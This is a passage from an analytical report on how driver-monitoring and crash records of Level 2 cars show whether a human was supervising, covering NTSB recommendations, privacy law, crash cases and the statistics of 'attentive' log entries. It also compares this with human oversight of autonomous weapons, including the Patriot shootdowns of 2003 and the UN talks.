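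But telematics cannot explain the whole gap. Without those reports, Tesla would still have about 415, more than four times the next company's total. Some of the remaining difference may come from how much Tesla owners use the automation, and some from how well it works. The crash counts collected under NHTSA's order cannot separate these explanations, because calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. Tesla's own count is also incomplete, as NHTSA found when it investigated Autopilot.

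### Recommendations from 2017 to 2026

The NTSB saw the recording problem coming. After the Williston crash, it made three recommendations in 2017:

- H-17-37 asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, and to make the data readily available to federal investigators.
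- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format, and to require carmakers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with the automation on.

By 2020 the NTSB had classified the response to all three recommendations as unacceptable. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order partly met the third. In 2024 NHTSA planned to consider adding automation data to Part 563, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

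In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations, again as unacceptable, and replaced them with narrower ones. In its letter to NHTSA, the NTSB asks for every new Level 2 car to have telematics that notify the carmaker of any crash it must report (H-26-2). It also asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that these cars record whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it blocked an attempt to turn it on, what warnings the driver received, and any faults in the safety systems (H-26-3).

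The new wording is easier to turn into a regulation because it names specific data and an existing rule that could cover them. It no longer explicitly includes access for investigators, but putting the data under Part 563 should help with that, since carmakers already have to make a reading tool available. It also omits the miles driven with automation on, so the reports still would not be enough to calculate a crash rate.

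H-26-3 also leaves gaze out of its minimum list, so it would not have required the car to store any of the gaze data, which showed the San Antonio driver repeatedly looking at the centre screen. A 20-second record would have preserved the warning he got eight seconds before impact, but not the one at 29 seconds.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

Privacy is one reason to leave gaze out of a mandatory record. A driver-facing camera films the driver's face throughout every journey, and the resulting data could interest an employer, an insurer or the other side in a divorce. One commenter on NHTSA's recorder rule argued that even data on speed, braking and seat belts needed clear limits on third-party access.

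EU law requires the distraction warning but limits how the camera's data can be kept and shared. Under Article 6 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, drowsiness and distraction warning systems must "not continuously record nor retain any data" beyond what they need to work. They must never make the data available to third parties, and the data must be "immediately deleted after processing".

Deleting gaze data protects drivers from surveillance, but it also removes evidence that might help them. A driver who was watching the road when the car swerved cannot use the deleted data to show it, and researchers cannot use it to check whether the software distinguishes attentive drivers from distracted ones. The company that trained the software may therefore know much more about its errors than regulators do.

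The article refers to the two warning systems but does not mention a Level 2 system's own driver monitoring, so a carmaker might argue that it could store the data from that monitoring, subject to general EU privacy law. The proposed list of warnings in UN Regulation 160 raises a similar question. Supporters of the list could argue that a warning is something the car did, and that recording when it occurred reveals much less about the driver than recording their gaze.

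The EU's crash recorder also has privacy limits. UNECE's regulation excludes the car's identification number, its location, the date and time, information about the driver, and all sound and video. The record would therefore not include a picture like the one the Mach-E took of each driver.

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder (EDR) the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The law covers only data held in the recorder, so an owner's rights may be less clear over telematics data the car has already sent to its maker, which can span months of driving.

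Some engineers think better security could ease the conflict. A vehicle-technology group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers urged NHTSA to adopt a standard that would distinguish human from machine control and lock the data so that only the owner and others with a legal right of access could open it with encrypted digital keys. The lock could stop a thief or a repair shop from copying or deleting the data, but it wouldn't settle who should have a legal right to read it.

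### The cabin video in Tempe

A complete record cannot prevent a death if nobody looks at it until afterward. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype meant to drive itself, not a Level 2 car, but the employee at the wheel had to watch it and take over if needed, much as a Level 2 driver does.

A cabin camera filmed the driver throughout the trip. The video showed her looking down for about a third of the drive and looking up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. Investigators could watch the whole drive instead of inferring this from steering torque or a few seconds of gaze data.

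Uber's managers could have watched such videos too. The NTSB found that they could check operators' behaviour after a drive but rarely did, and it named the company's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing cause of the crash. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, who might have noticed that the operator was inattentive. After the crash, it returned to two employees per car and added monitoring that could detect inattention during the drive.

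Even occasional checks could have been effective against a habit. If a manager reviews a random one in 20 trips, an operator who uses a phone on every trip has this chance of being caught within 40 trips:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Prosecutors later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. Recordings of this kind could have helped the company correct its operators in time, but they were used mainly as evidence against one of them.

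### The disputed data in Benavides v. Tesla

If the carmaker holds the record, people who need it may have trouble getting it. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was looking for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

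Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Their lawyers asked for the detailed crash data, and Tesla said it could not find it. An expert for the plaintiffs then examined the car's computer and found evidence that it had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla within minutes of the crash, then deleted its copy. Tesla later found the data on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding the data, but Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not meant to mislead anyone.

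In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The verdict also covered Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so it does not show how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury.

The case does show the weakness of a record that exists only on the maker's servers. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because traces of the upload had survived in the wrecked car and they could pay an expert to look for them. Most people in a crash could neither pay an expert nor challenge the maker's account.

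### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

Recorded data can also count against the driver. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

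Tesla had published the same account four days after the crash, more than three weeks before the NTSB, according to Covering Katy News. By then, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was quoting a statement that the car had reached 73 mph and that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB released its findings. This time Tesla's early account agreed with the investigators', but the public could not check it when it came out.

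The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose that speed, but much weaker evidence of what the driver was doing. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. A driver's foot can press the pedal because he wants to go faster, mistakes it for the brake or has lost consciousness, and the pedal sensor may give the same reading in all three cases. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Cabin camera footage could help, if the car saved any.

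## How much does an "attentive" entry in a log prove?

An "attentive" entry shows that the software did not detect the driver looking away for too long. It is stronger evidence that the driver was supervising the car if the software is rarely wrong and drivers in that situation are rarely disengaged. The same entry can therefore be very reliable on an ordinary trip but weak evidence after a crash, when the driver is more likely to have been disengaged.

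### Does the log measure supervision?

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale can be accurate to 100 grams and still be a poor measure of fitness. Similarly, a camera can correctly detect that a driver is looking through the windshield while the driver is daydreaming or, like the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track, waiting for the car to brake.

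An investigator who treats an "attentive" entry as proof of supervision assumes that the software identified the right gaze zone, that its rule for distraction is sensible, and that a driver who satisfies the rule is following the traffic. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. In San Antonio, the software recorded the driver's repeated looks at the centre screen but still classed him as attentive. In Philadelphia, it probably misclassified a look at a phone as a look at the road.

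A valid measure of distraction should also be unaffected by other impairments. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) developed separate algorithms to detect distraction, drowsiness and alcohol impairment in simulator drivers (*NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, first released in 2022). Each algorithm had some success with its own target, but results were mixed when the researchers applied the algorithms to drivers with a different impairment. A "distracted" entry could therefore come from a driver who is tired or drunk.

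### The same entry before and after a crash

Here is an example with invented numbers. A system flags 90% of the moments when drivers are disengaged and wrongly flags 5% of the moments when they are engaged. Drivers are disengaged 10% of the time in ordinary driving, but 80% of the drivers in a set of crashes were disengaged just before impact. The table shows the system's results for 1,000 moments of ordinary driving and 1,000 moments just before impact.

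| | Ordinary driving | Just before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged moments | 100 | 800 |
| Disengaged moments logged as "attentive" | 10 | 80 |
| Engaged moments | 900 | 200 |
| Engaged moments logged as "attentive" | 855 | 190 |
| "Attentive" entries that are wrong | 10 of 865 (about 1%) | 80 of 270 (about 30%) |
| "Distracted" entries that are wrong | 45 of 135 (33%) | 10 of 730 (about 1%) |

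The software is equally good in both columns. An "attentive" entry is wrong far more often before a crash because there are many more disengaged drivers for the software to miss. In general:

share of "attentive" entries that are wrong = m × d / (m × d + (1 − f) × (1 − d))

Here m is the share of disengaged moments that the system misses, f is the share of engaged moments that it wrongly flags, and d is the share of moments in which drivers are disengaged.

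Even if 99% of a system's "attentive" entries are correct overall, an investigator cannot apply that figure to a crash and has to start from the other evidence. Suppose a driver had a clear view of a stopped car for several seconds and neither braked nor steered. If 95% of drivers in such crashes were disengaged, the "attentive" entry would be wrong two times in three.

The 30% figure may also be too low if the system's warnings work. When the software catches a distracted driver, its warning may prevent a crash, but drivers it misses get no warning, so they would be overrepresented among the disengaged drivers who crash. If warnings prevented half the crashes among the disengaged drivers the software caught, it would have missed 18% of the disengaged drivers who still crashed, and 43% of the "attentive" entries would be wrong.

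### Errors that repeat

A crash log can contain 25 "attentive" readings from the last five seconds, but how much they prove together depends on whether the system's errors are independent. If the system missed each disengaged moment independently with a probability of 10%, it would miss even three in a row only once in a thousand times. But if the driver is looking at a phone and the software mistakes this for looking at the road, all 25 readings are wrong for the same reason, and together they provide no more evidence than one reading.

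Errors in real cars tend to repeat. Miller and colleagues examined the stretches of driving where the software's output differed most from hand-checked video. A likely cause was the steering wheel during a turn in 33% of these stretches, the driver's arm or hand in 28% and the seating position in 5%. In more than half of the rest, the driver was wearing glasses or sunglasses. The researchers did not regard these causes as proven, but all of them can last for a whole turn, a whole trip or as long as the driver owns the car.

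An average error rate doesn't show whether a system's misses are spread across drivers or concentrated in a few. A system that misses 10% of disengaged moments might miss one in ten for every driver, or all of them for one driver in ten and none for the rest. If the misses were random, a manager who reviewed several trips would probably still catch a driver with a bad habit. But if the system always missed the same driver, all of that driver's trips would look fine, and a longer log would only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

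Tests should therefore report error rates separately for each driver, posture and type of eyewear.

### Ways to test the verdict

To find a system's error rates, researchers need an independent standard for whether the driver was engaged, usually called *ground truth*, but every available standard has weaknesses.

People can check the software by coding video of the driver without seeing its output, as Miller and colleagues did. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* (2023), the journal version of their work, used video of 24 drivers. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023), the study's algorithms were about 50% accurate when drivers were not distracted, and one was only 30% accurate when they were highly distracted. Random guessing among the study's four levels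 of distraction would be right 25% of the time. Human coders can see a phone that the software misses, but they cannot see whether a driver is daydreaming.

When researchers stage distraction, they don't have to judge what the driver was doing, because they tell the driver when to look away. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring organisation AAA, used this method on a Californian toll road. Four researchers took turns driving four Level 2 cars at 63 mph behind a lead car, while a colleague watched the traffic. The driver took their hands off the wheel and looked down until the car warned them, looked up for about five seconds, and repeated this for ten minutes.

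The two cars with driver-facing cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, warned drivers after 5 to 8 seconds on average. The two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3, took about 50 seconds longer. The Tesla consistently warned after 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai took from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. The camera systems worked about as well at night as by day, though a low sun on the driver's face delayed some warnings slightly.

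This is good evidence that cameras detect a long look down much sooner than steering sensors do. But AAA's drivers were deliberately disengaged, so the test could not measure how often the cars would wrongly flag an attentive driver. When the drivers tried to avoid warnings by varying their head, eye and hand movements, they went more than two minutes between warnings on average with the camera systems, and more than five with the steering systems. A log might well have recorded them as attentive during those minutes.

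Results also depend on how drivers look away. The Subaru's warnings came about four seconds later when drivers moved only their eyes than when they also turned their heads. Biondi and colleagues describe a study of everyday driving in which these eye-only "lizard" glances were far more common than "owl" glances, which involve turning the head. A staged test that relied on head turns would therefore overstate how well a system works in everyday driving.

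Researchers can also question drivers during or soon after a task, which is one of the few ways to learn what they were thinking. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* tested a gaze-based method of detecting cognitive distraction, and used drivers' ratings to check that a mental task had distracted them. The method was 68% accurate and detected 65% of the distraction. These results came from 28 drivers, after the researchers had excluded five with invalid eye-tracking data and eight whom the task had not clearly distracted. A car cannot exclude drivers whose eyes it fails to track, so the method would probably do worse on the road.

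Response time bears more directly on safety. Biondi and colleagues summarise an on-road study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac in which drivers' vigilance declined more with the automation on than in manual driving, though how much more varied considerably between the cars. Researchers could check whether "attentive" entries became less reliable as responses slowed.

A surprise hazard tests supervision most directly, because the driver has to notice a problem and act on it. But it can surprise each person only once, so measuring a miss rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points would require about 380 disengaged drivers, five times the number of people in the Volvo experiment.

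Many tests are weaker than these. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* found that researchers mostly compare a detection method with other versions of itself, so it is hard to tell which methods are better. Brown and colleagues used AttenD, the gaze-based buffer, as their ground truth for distraction. An algorithm that matched AttenD perfectly would copy all its mistakes, including the false alarms NHTSA had found in its earlier simulator tests.

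The way researchers score a test can also make it look better than it is. In the invented example, the system is right in 94.5% of ordinary moments, but software that always recorded "attentive" would be right in 90%. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the example is 79.2%, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.74. Software that always recorded "attentive" would have a kappa of 0.

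### When two signals agree

Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a second system has the same error rates as the one in the example, and its errors are independent of the first system's. If both record "attentive" just before a crash, the chance that the driver was disengaged falls from 30% to about 4%. But if the second system misses exactly the same disengaged drivers as the first, the chance stays at about 30%.

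Steering torque and gaze sensors miss some of the same kinds of inattention. When both register an attentive driver, they rule out one who has let go of the wheel to look at the centre screen. But a driver who is daydreaming with a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road passes both checks, and so may one who rests a phone on top of the wheel.

More detailed analysis of the same camera's data may help detect mind wandering. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* reports that a statistical model of gaze patterns could distinguish drivers who were supervising correctly from those whose minds were wandering a lot. But if the camera system records a glance at a phone as a glance at the road, the model receives the same wrong data. Phone records would be more useful in that case because they do not depend on the camera, as the Mountain View investigation showed.

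### Missing readings and software versions

A log must distinguish "attentive" from "no valid reading". Suppose it has 1,000 readings: 700 attentive, 100 distracted and 200 missing. Ignoring the missing ones makes the driver look attentive 87.5% of the time. The true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, even if the other 800 readings are all correct.

The missing readings are unlikely to be a random sample of the trip. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which the software could not tell where the driver was looking. Usually, the driver's posture or an object, such as the steering wheel or a drink, hid the face. Someone who is sipping a drink or leaning over may be less attentive than during the rest of the trip.

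The log should also record the software version, because an update can change what an entry means. AAA listed the version in each of its four test cars, including a Tesla that did not yet use its cabin camera to monitor the driver. In the same model, a lack of warnings might therefore mean that the driver touched the wheel or that the driver watched the road, depending on the version.

For each verdict, a useful log would record the gaze zone, the system's confidence, the reason for any gap, and the time limits in force. Investigators could then apply a stricter rule to the same data. The NTSB could question the verdict in San Antonio only because the module had also stored the gaze zones.

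### Is absence easier to prove than presence?

A log entry that confirms inattention is usually stronger evidence than one that confirms a sign of attention, because supervision requires several things at once. A driver who reads a screen for five seconds is not watching the road during that time, wherever their hands are and whatever they are thinking about. Looking at the road for five seconds meets only one of the requirements.

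Torque sensing shows the limits of this rule. The sensor can fail to detect hands that are on the wheel, and hands-free driving does not require them there. The rule therefore works only if supervision requires the missing thing and the sensor can reliably detect its absence.

Cameras do not always meet the second condition. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection* tested a prototype on 27 people, who looked left, right, up and down on request. The prototype detected every look away, but recognised only 20 of the 27 people when they faced forward normally. If it classed the other seven as distracted, its "distracted" entries would be weaker evidence than its "attentive" ones, at least about where the driver was looking. With only 27 people tested, the true rate of missed looks away could still be up to about 10%.

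| Log entry | What it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Torque detected | Something was turning or resisting the wheel | The driver may have been looking elsewhere |
| No torque detected | Very little on its own | Light or balanced grip, or hands-free driving |
| Long look at a screen or lap | The driver was not watching the road | Gaze error, especially near the edge of a zone |
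| Look at the windshield | The eyes pointed roughly towards the road | A phone in the way, mind wandering or misplaced trust |
| Eyes closed for several seconds | The driver could not see the road | Lowered eyelids can look closed |
| No valid reading | Nothing about attention | The cause of the gap may itself matter |
| Timely correction of the car's steering | The driver noticed that error and acted | Covers only a few seconds |

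A correction by the driver is an exception to the rule, because its presence in the log is strong evidence of attention, as it was for the Mountain View driver's earlier commutes. But an attentive driver has few chances to make a correction when the car drives well.

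## How far does supervising a weapon resemble supervising a car?

Supervising a weapon is most like supervising a Level 2 car when the weapon attacks by itself unless the operator stops it. Both operator and driver spend long periods watching a machine that works well, and must step in quickly when it fails. But the operator often sees the target only through the weapon system's own display, and has to judge who or what it is and whether an attack would be lawful.

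### Approval, veto and abort

There are three main ways to supervise an automated weapon. They differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Closest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each attack that the system proposes | No attack | A car that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it |
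| Veto | Watches the system select and attack targets, and can stop it | The attack goes ahead | A Level 2 car |
| Launch with a chance to abort | Chooses the area, time and kind of target, then releases the weapon | The attack goes ahead | A driverless car that somebody could stop by radio |

Military writers often call approval "human in the loop" and veto "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first term to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But these terms are not agreed legal classes, and the actual degree of control depends on how the weapon is built and used, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out.

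Some attacks are hard to classify. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, which Outlook India summarises, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks.

The effect of an operator's inattention depends on the type of supervision. If the weapon needs approval to attack, an inattentive operator causes no attack unless they approve one without checking it. If the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, inattention lets a mistaken attack go ahead, just as an inattentive Level 2 driver lets the car continue towards an obstacle. After launch, attention helps only while the radio link works and the weapon sends back enough information to reveal a mistake. The person who activated the weapon may not know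 exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

### What makes human control meaningful?

In the debate about autonomous weapons, many people argue that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They often disagree about what makes control meaningful, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes. The best-known philosophical answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

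- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Both conditions apply to the whole system, including the people who design and use it, so having a human authorise each attack doesn't guarantee meaningful control. If an operator approves every target without knowing how the software chose it, the weapon may fail both conditions.

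Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied the tracking condition to cars that share the driving with a person. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) explains that, to meet this condition, the car should respond to moral reasons such as obeying the rules, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. A car that changes lanes more roughly than the driver wants fails at the tactical level, even if it gets the driver home.

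Calvert and others have developed frameworks for checking the two conditions in practice. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combined measures of drivers' behaviour with their reports of how much control they felt. The reports can differ from the behaviour, since a driver may feel in control of a car that is about to do something unexpected.

When the Ford Mach-E drove towards a stationary vehicle without slowing, it failed the tracking condition, because nobody involved wanted it to do that. The tracing condition is more complicated to apply because the driver was responsible for watching the road, but Ford's engineers knew that the cruise control had this limit and the owner's manual did not mention it, so they may be partly responsible.

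People may have to control a weapon before launch if it operates without contact afterwards. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions that people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system. A directive could, for example, rule out attacks near a hospital. But it covers only the situations that the people who wrote it foresaw. If a school bus drives into the target area, the weapon must recognise it or somebody must still be able to call off the attack.

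### What US policy requires

American policy uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

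The directive does not set a fixed level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The 2018 paper also argued that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

Experts disagree about what the policy requires after launch. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets it as requiring that people can understand, intervene in and override the system. An article in War on the Rocks objects that the term "loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons do not have. It argues that the important human judgment comes when someone authorises force before deploying the weapon, and notes that the directive bans no type of autonomous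 weapon.

If War on the Rocks is right, an operator could comply with the policy without watching the weapon after launch, so a record of the operator's attention during the attack would do little to show whether they had complied. The record would matter much more under the Lieber Institute's interpretation, because an operator has to notice a problem to override the system in time.

The Pentagon may also be moving from requiring human approval towards giving humans a veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's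 AI did not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine envisions future systems and the official described current ones.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. That same month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, without defining it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

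### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft of possible rules by a group of government experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase omits the word "meaningful". The UN's disarmament office lists an event that campaigners held during the September 2026 session about the "retreat" from that word (UNODA, 2026).

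The group's July 2026 draft was more detailed, and a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), highlighted the draft's practical measures for human judgement and control. The draft would also have banned weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. Traceability here concerns how the weapon works, so a state could record every decision the weapon's software made without recording whether anyone had checked it.

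The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to their chair in a United Nations (2026) meeting transcript. The agreement still allowed very different interpretations. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's representative said that the references to human judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

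According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaign groups wanted the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to start a year of treaty negotiations. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. CCW decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 member countries could block them.

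The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (both quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The existing law of war applies to these weapons, but no treaty specifies how closely a person must supervise them.

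### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three people. A Patriot's radar and software track airborne objects and classify them, for example as aircraft or missiles. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless they stop it.

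The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The plane's identification signal was probably not working. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

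A different kind of error brought down the Hornet, according to Paul Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official, in *Army of None*. A false missile track appeared on a battery's display, and headquarters told the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered an attack.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the incidents on poor identification equipment, a poor shared picture of the airspace, and largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight.

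The numbers show how a rare error can become a large share of a weapon's attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one for every 20,000. But they engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Of these 11 targets, two were friendly:

2 / (9 + 2) = 18%

Friendly planes far outnumber missiles, so software that rarely mistakes a friendly plane for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its missile warnings. A crew that knows only that the system is usually right will trust those warnings too much.

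John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, studied the human side of these failures. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew lacks the expertise to question it. He blames training that relied on routine drills, and the Army's habit of automating tasks without working out what the remaining human role required. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school had asked how to keep crews vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

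The shootdowns are better evidence of misplaced trust than of boredom. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching its display, but decided to fire based on a wrong classification. The crew acted when it should have waited, whereas drivers who trusted the car on the Volvo test track failed to act when they should have. In both cases, a gaze record could have shown people paying attention.

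### Experiments on boredom and trust

Evidence about boredom comes mainly from simulators. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), 30 volunteers supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles did much of their own planning, and the volunteers had to contribute only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition.

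The participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. That person switched between the task and other things, checking in often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

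This makes total watching time a poor measure of how well someone supervises. The timing of attention matters too, as it does for glances before a crash. But the volunteers were not working as combat crews, and nobody could die if they missed something. The regular switching might also work less well when a failure can come at any moment and leaves the operator only a minute to react.

Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, used eye movements to model how aware people were of events while supervising several simulated vehicles. Their model linked awareness to how people scanned the display and divided their attention among its parts. It covered only whether people perceived what was happening, not whether they understood it or could predict what would happen next.

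Blinking may also indicate a decline in vigilance. McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of Vigilance Performance Using Eye Blinks*, had 19 people do a monitoring task on four days while wearing an eye tracker. As their performance fell, they blinked more often and for longer. The study used a laboratory task relevant to jobs such as air traffic control and did not test weapon crews.

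*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examines trust instead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make new operators less careful, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effects of training. The participants were members of the public who looked at pictures in a survey. Trained crews might recognise aircraft better, but the Patriot crews show that training can also teach people to trust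 a machine too much.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A driver can check the car's perception by looking through the windshield, and may see a stopped car that the sensors miss. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such view. Their display showed a missile, and watching it more closely would not have shown them a plane. The closest equivalent would be a driver with a blacked-out windshield, relying on the picture of traffic on the car's centre screen.

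Weapon operators need independent information to check their display, such as another radar or a call to headquarters. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was poorly connected because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A camera could have recorded that the crew watched the display, but not that the display was wrong.

Weapon operators also tend to work in teams, whereas a driver usually supervises alone. A colleague can catch an error, but team members may assume that someone else has checked. Teams also make responsibility harder to trace. In Scharre's account of the Hornet, one person ordered the launchers ready, others carried out the order, and someone had earlier chosen automatic mode, so watching any one of them closely would not have explained the launch.

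Supervising a weapon requires harder judgments than supervising a car. A driver needs to know that something is in the way, but rarely who is inside it. Under the law of war, the people planning and carrying out an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. An operator might see a truck clearly without knowing whether it carries soldiers or refugees. Judging whether civilian harm would be disproportionate also requires knowing the target's military value, which may not appear on the screen.

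Braking is often a safe choice for a driver in doubt. For an air-defence crew, holding fire may save a friendly plane or let a missile kill the people the crew is protecting. The enemy may also try to jam the weapon's communications or fool its sensors, while other road users rarely try to deceive a car.

Finally, a driver usually learns within seconds whether the car made a mistake, but a weapon operator may never find out who was at the place the weapon struck. Suppose an operator approves 50 attacks, five of them mistaken, and learns the truth about any given attack only one time in ten. The chance of hearing about none of the mistakes is:

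0.9⁵ = 59%

This operator would more likely than not see a perfect record, and could become more confident in a system that was wrong one time in ten.

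## What could an attention log show about a weapon operator?

An attention log could show what a weapon operator looked at before approving an attack, and for how long. It would be much weaker evidence that the operator had checked the target. The closest published proposal would record operators' hands, screens and commands, but not their gaze, so the case for logging gaze as well rests mainly on research with drivers.

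### Proposals for recording operators

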